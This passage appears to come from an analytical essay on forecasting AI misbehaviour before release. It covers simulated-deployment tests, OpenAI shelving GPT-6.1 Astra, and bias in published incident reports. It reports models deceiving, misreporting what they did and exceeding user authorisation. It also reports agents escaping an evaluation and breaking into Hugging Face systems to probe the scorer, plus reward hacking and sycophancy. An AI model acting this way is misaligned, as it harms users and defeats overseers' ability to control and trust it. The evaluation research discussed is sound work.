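Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, the code and records of earlier responses. Another model mistook these simulations for the real thing in 49.5% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers used this set-up to preview GPT-5.5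 on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, and GPT-5.5 showed more misaligned behaviour than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the forecasts were still right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. An independent auditor could therefore learn something useful from public chats, but not enough to overrule a developer's own figures.

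### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, it said it had shelved the model because internal tests showed that the model did not meet the company's safety and alignment standards. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking them.

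GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. But it was better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which is stopping before a task is complete.

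Those two changes could have a common cause. If training rewards a model for completing tasks regardless of how it does so, it will favour persistence, including past the limits a user has set. This is a conjecture, because OpenAI has not yet investigated what caused the regression or linked it to any reward.

OpenAI's decision not to release the model shows that a developer can let a bad alignment result outweigh better performance, which did not happen with Grok 4.1. But without a release, nobody can judge how accurate the tests were by comparing their results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be careful after its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying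 to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### Why published incidents give no failure rate

OpenAI linked GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins to particular rewards, and it classes calculator hacking as reward hacking. Anthropic traced both of its cases to other causes, and xAI has not given a cause for Grok 4.1's sycophancy. GPT-4o is the only release described so far with good evidence that the same kind of judgement helped to train the model and then to approve it. Llama 4's leaderboard entry is related, but Meta never released that version to the public.

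These cases don't show how often launches fail because of a shared evaluator. Calculating that rate requires the total number of launches, and developers rarely write about updates that caused no trouble. They also have little reason to publicise faults they found and fixed before many people noticed.

The share of faults due to rewards is just as uncertain, because some faults are more likely to become public than others. Suppose a developer has 20 faulty releases, four of them because of a reward. It publishes half of the reward cases, because they make interesting research, but only one in eight of the others. Readers will then see two of each, and rewards will seem to cause half of all faults when they cause a fifth. If the developer instead publishes fewer of its reward cases because it finds them more embarrassing than its server bugs, readers will underestimate the share due to rewards.

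The published accounts show signs of such selection. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share so much technical detail and did so because of the scope and complexity of the bugs. OpenAI first measured the goblin habit in November 2025 and published its explanation on 29 April 2026. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) shows that by 28 April, people outside the company had found the instruction against goblins in Codex and were joking about it online. OpenAI might have published anyway, but a less amusing habit that outsiders hadn't noticed could easily have gone unpublished.

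Developers also investigate their own failures, usually with data that nobody else can see, so outsiders can't check whether they examined every reward or stopped at the first plausible explanation. Some causes are also harder to find than others. The goblins were easier to trace because developers could count a word, and its uses clustered in a setting with its own reward. A slight increase in agreement with users would provide no such clues, and might never be linked to the reward that produced it.

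Honest mistakes can go unnoticed for the same reason. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, xAI discovered that the refusal tests in its earlier cards had used only the English prompts from a six-language test set. It disclosed and corrected the error, but until then readers could not have known that the published results covered only English.

OpenAI's replay study avoids some of these problems because it fixed the categories in advance and reported all of them, including those where nothing went wrong. The forum version, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, proposes that developers treat safety evaluations as forecasts and publish a scorecard after each release. If several developers did this for every launch, outsiders could start to estimate how often tests fail. They would still need to know which evaluators each developer had used in training to estimate how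 many failures came from using the same evaluator for both training and testing.
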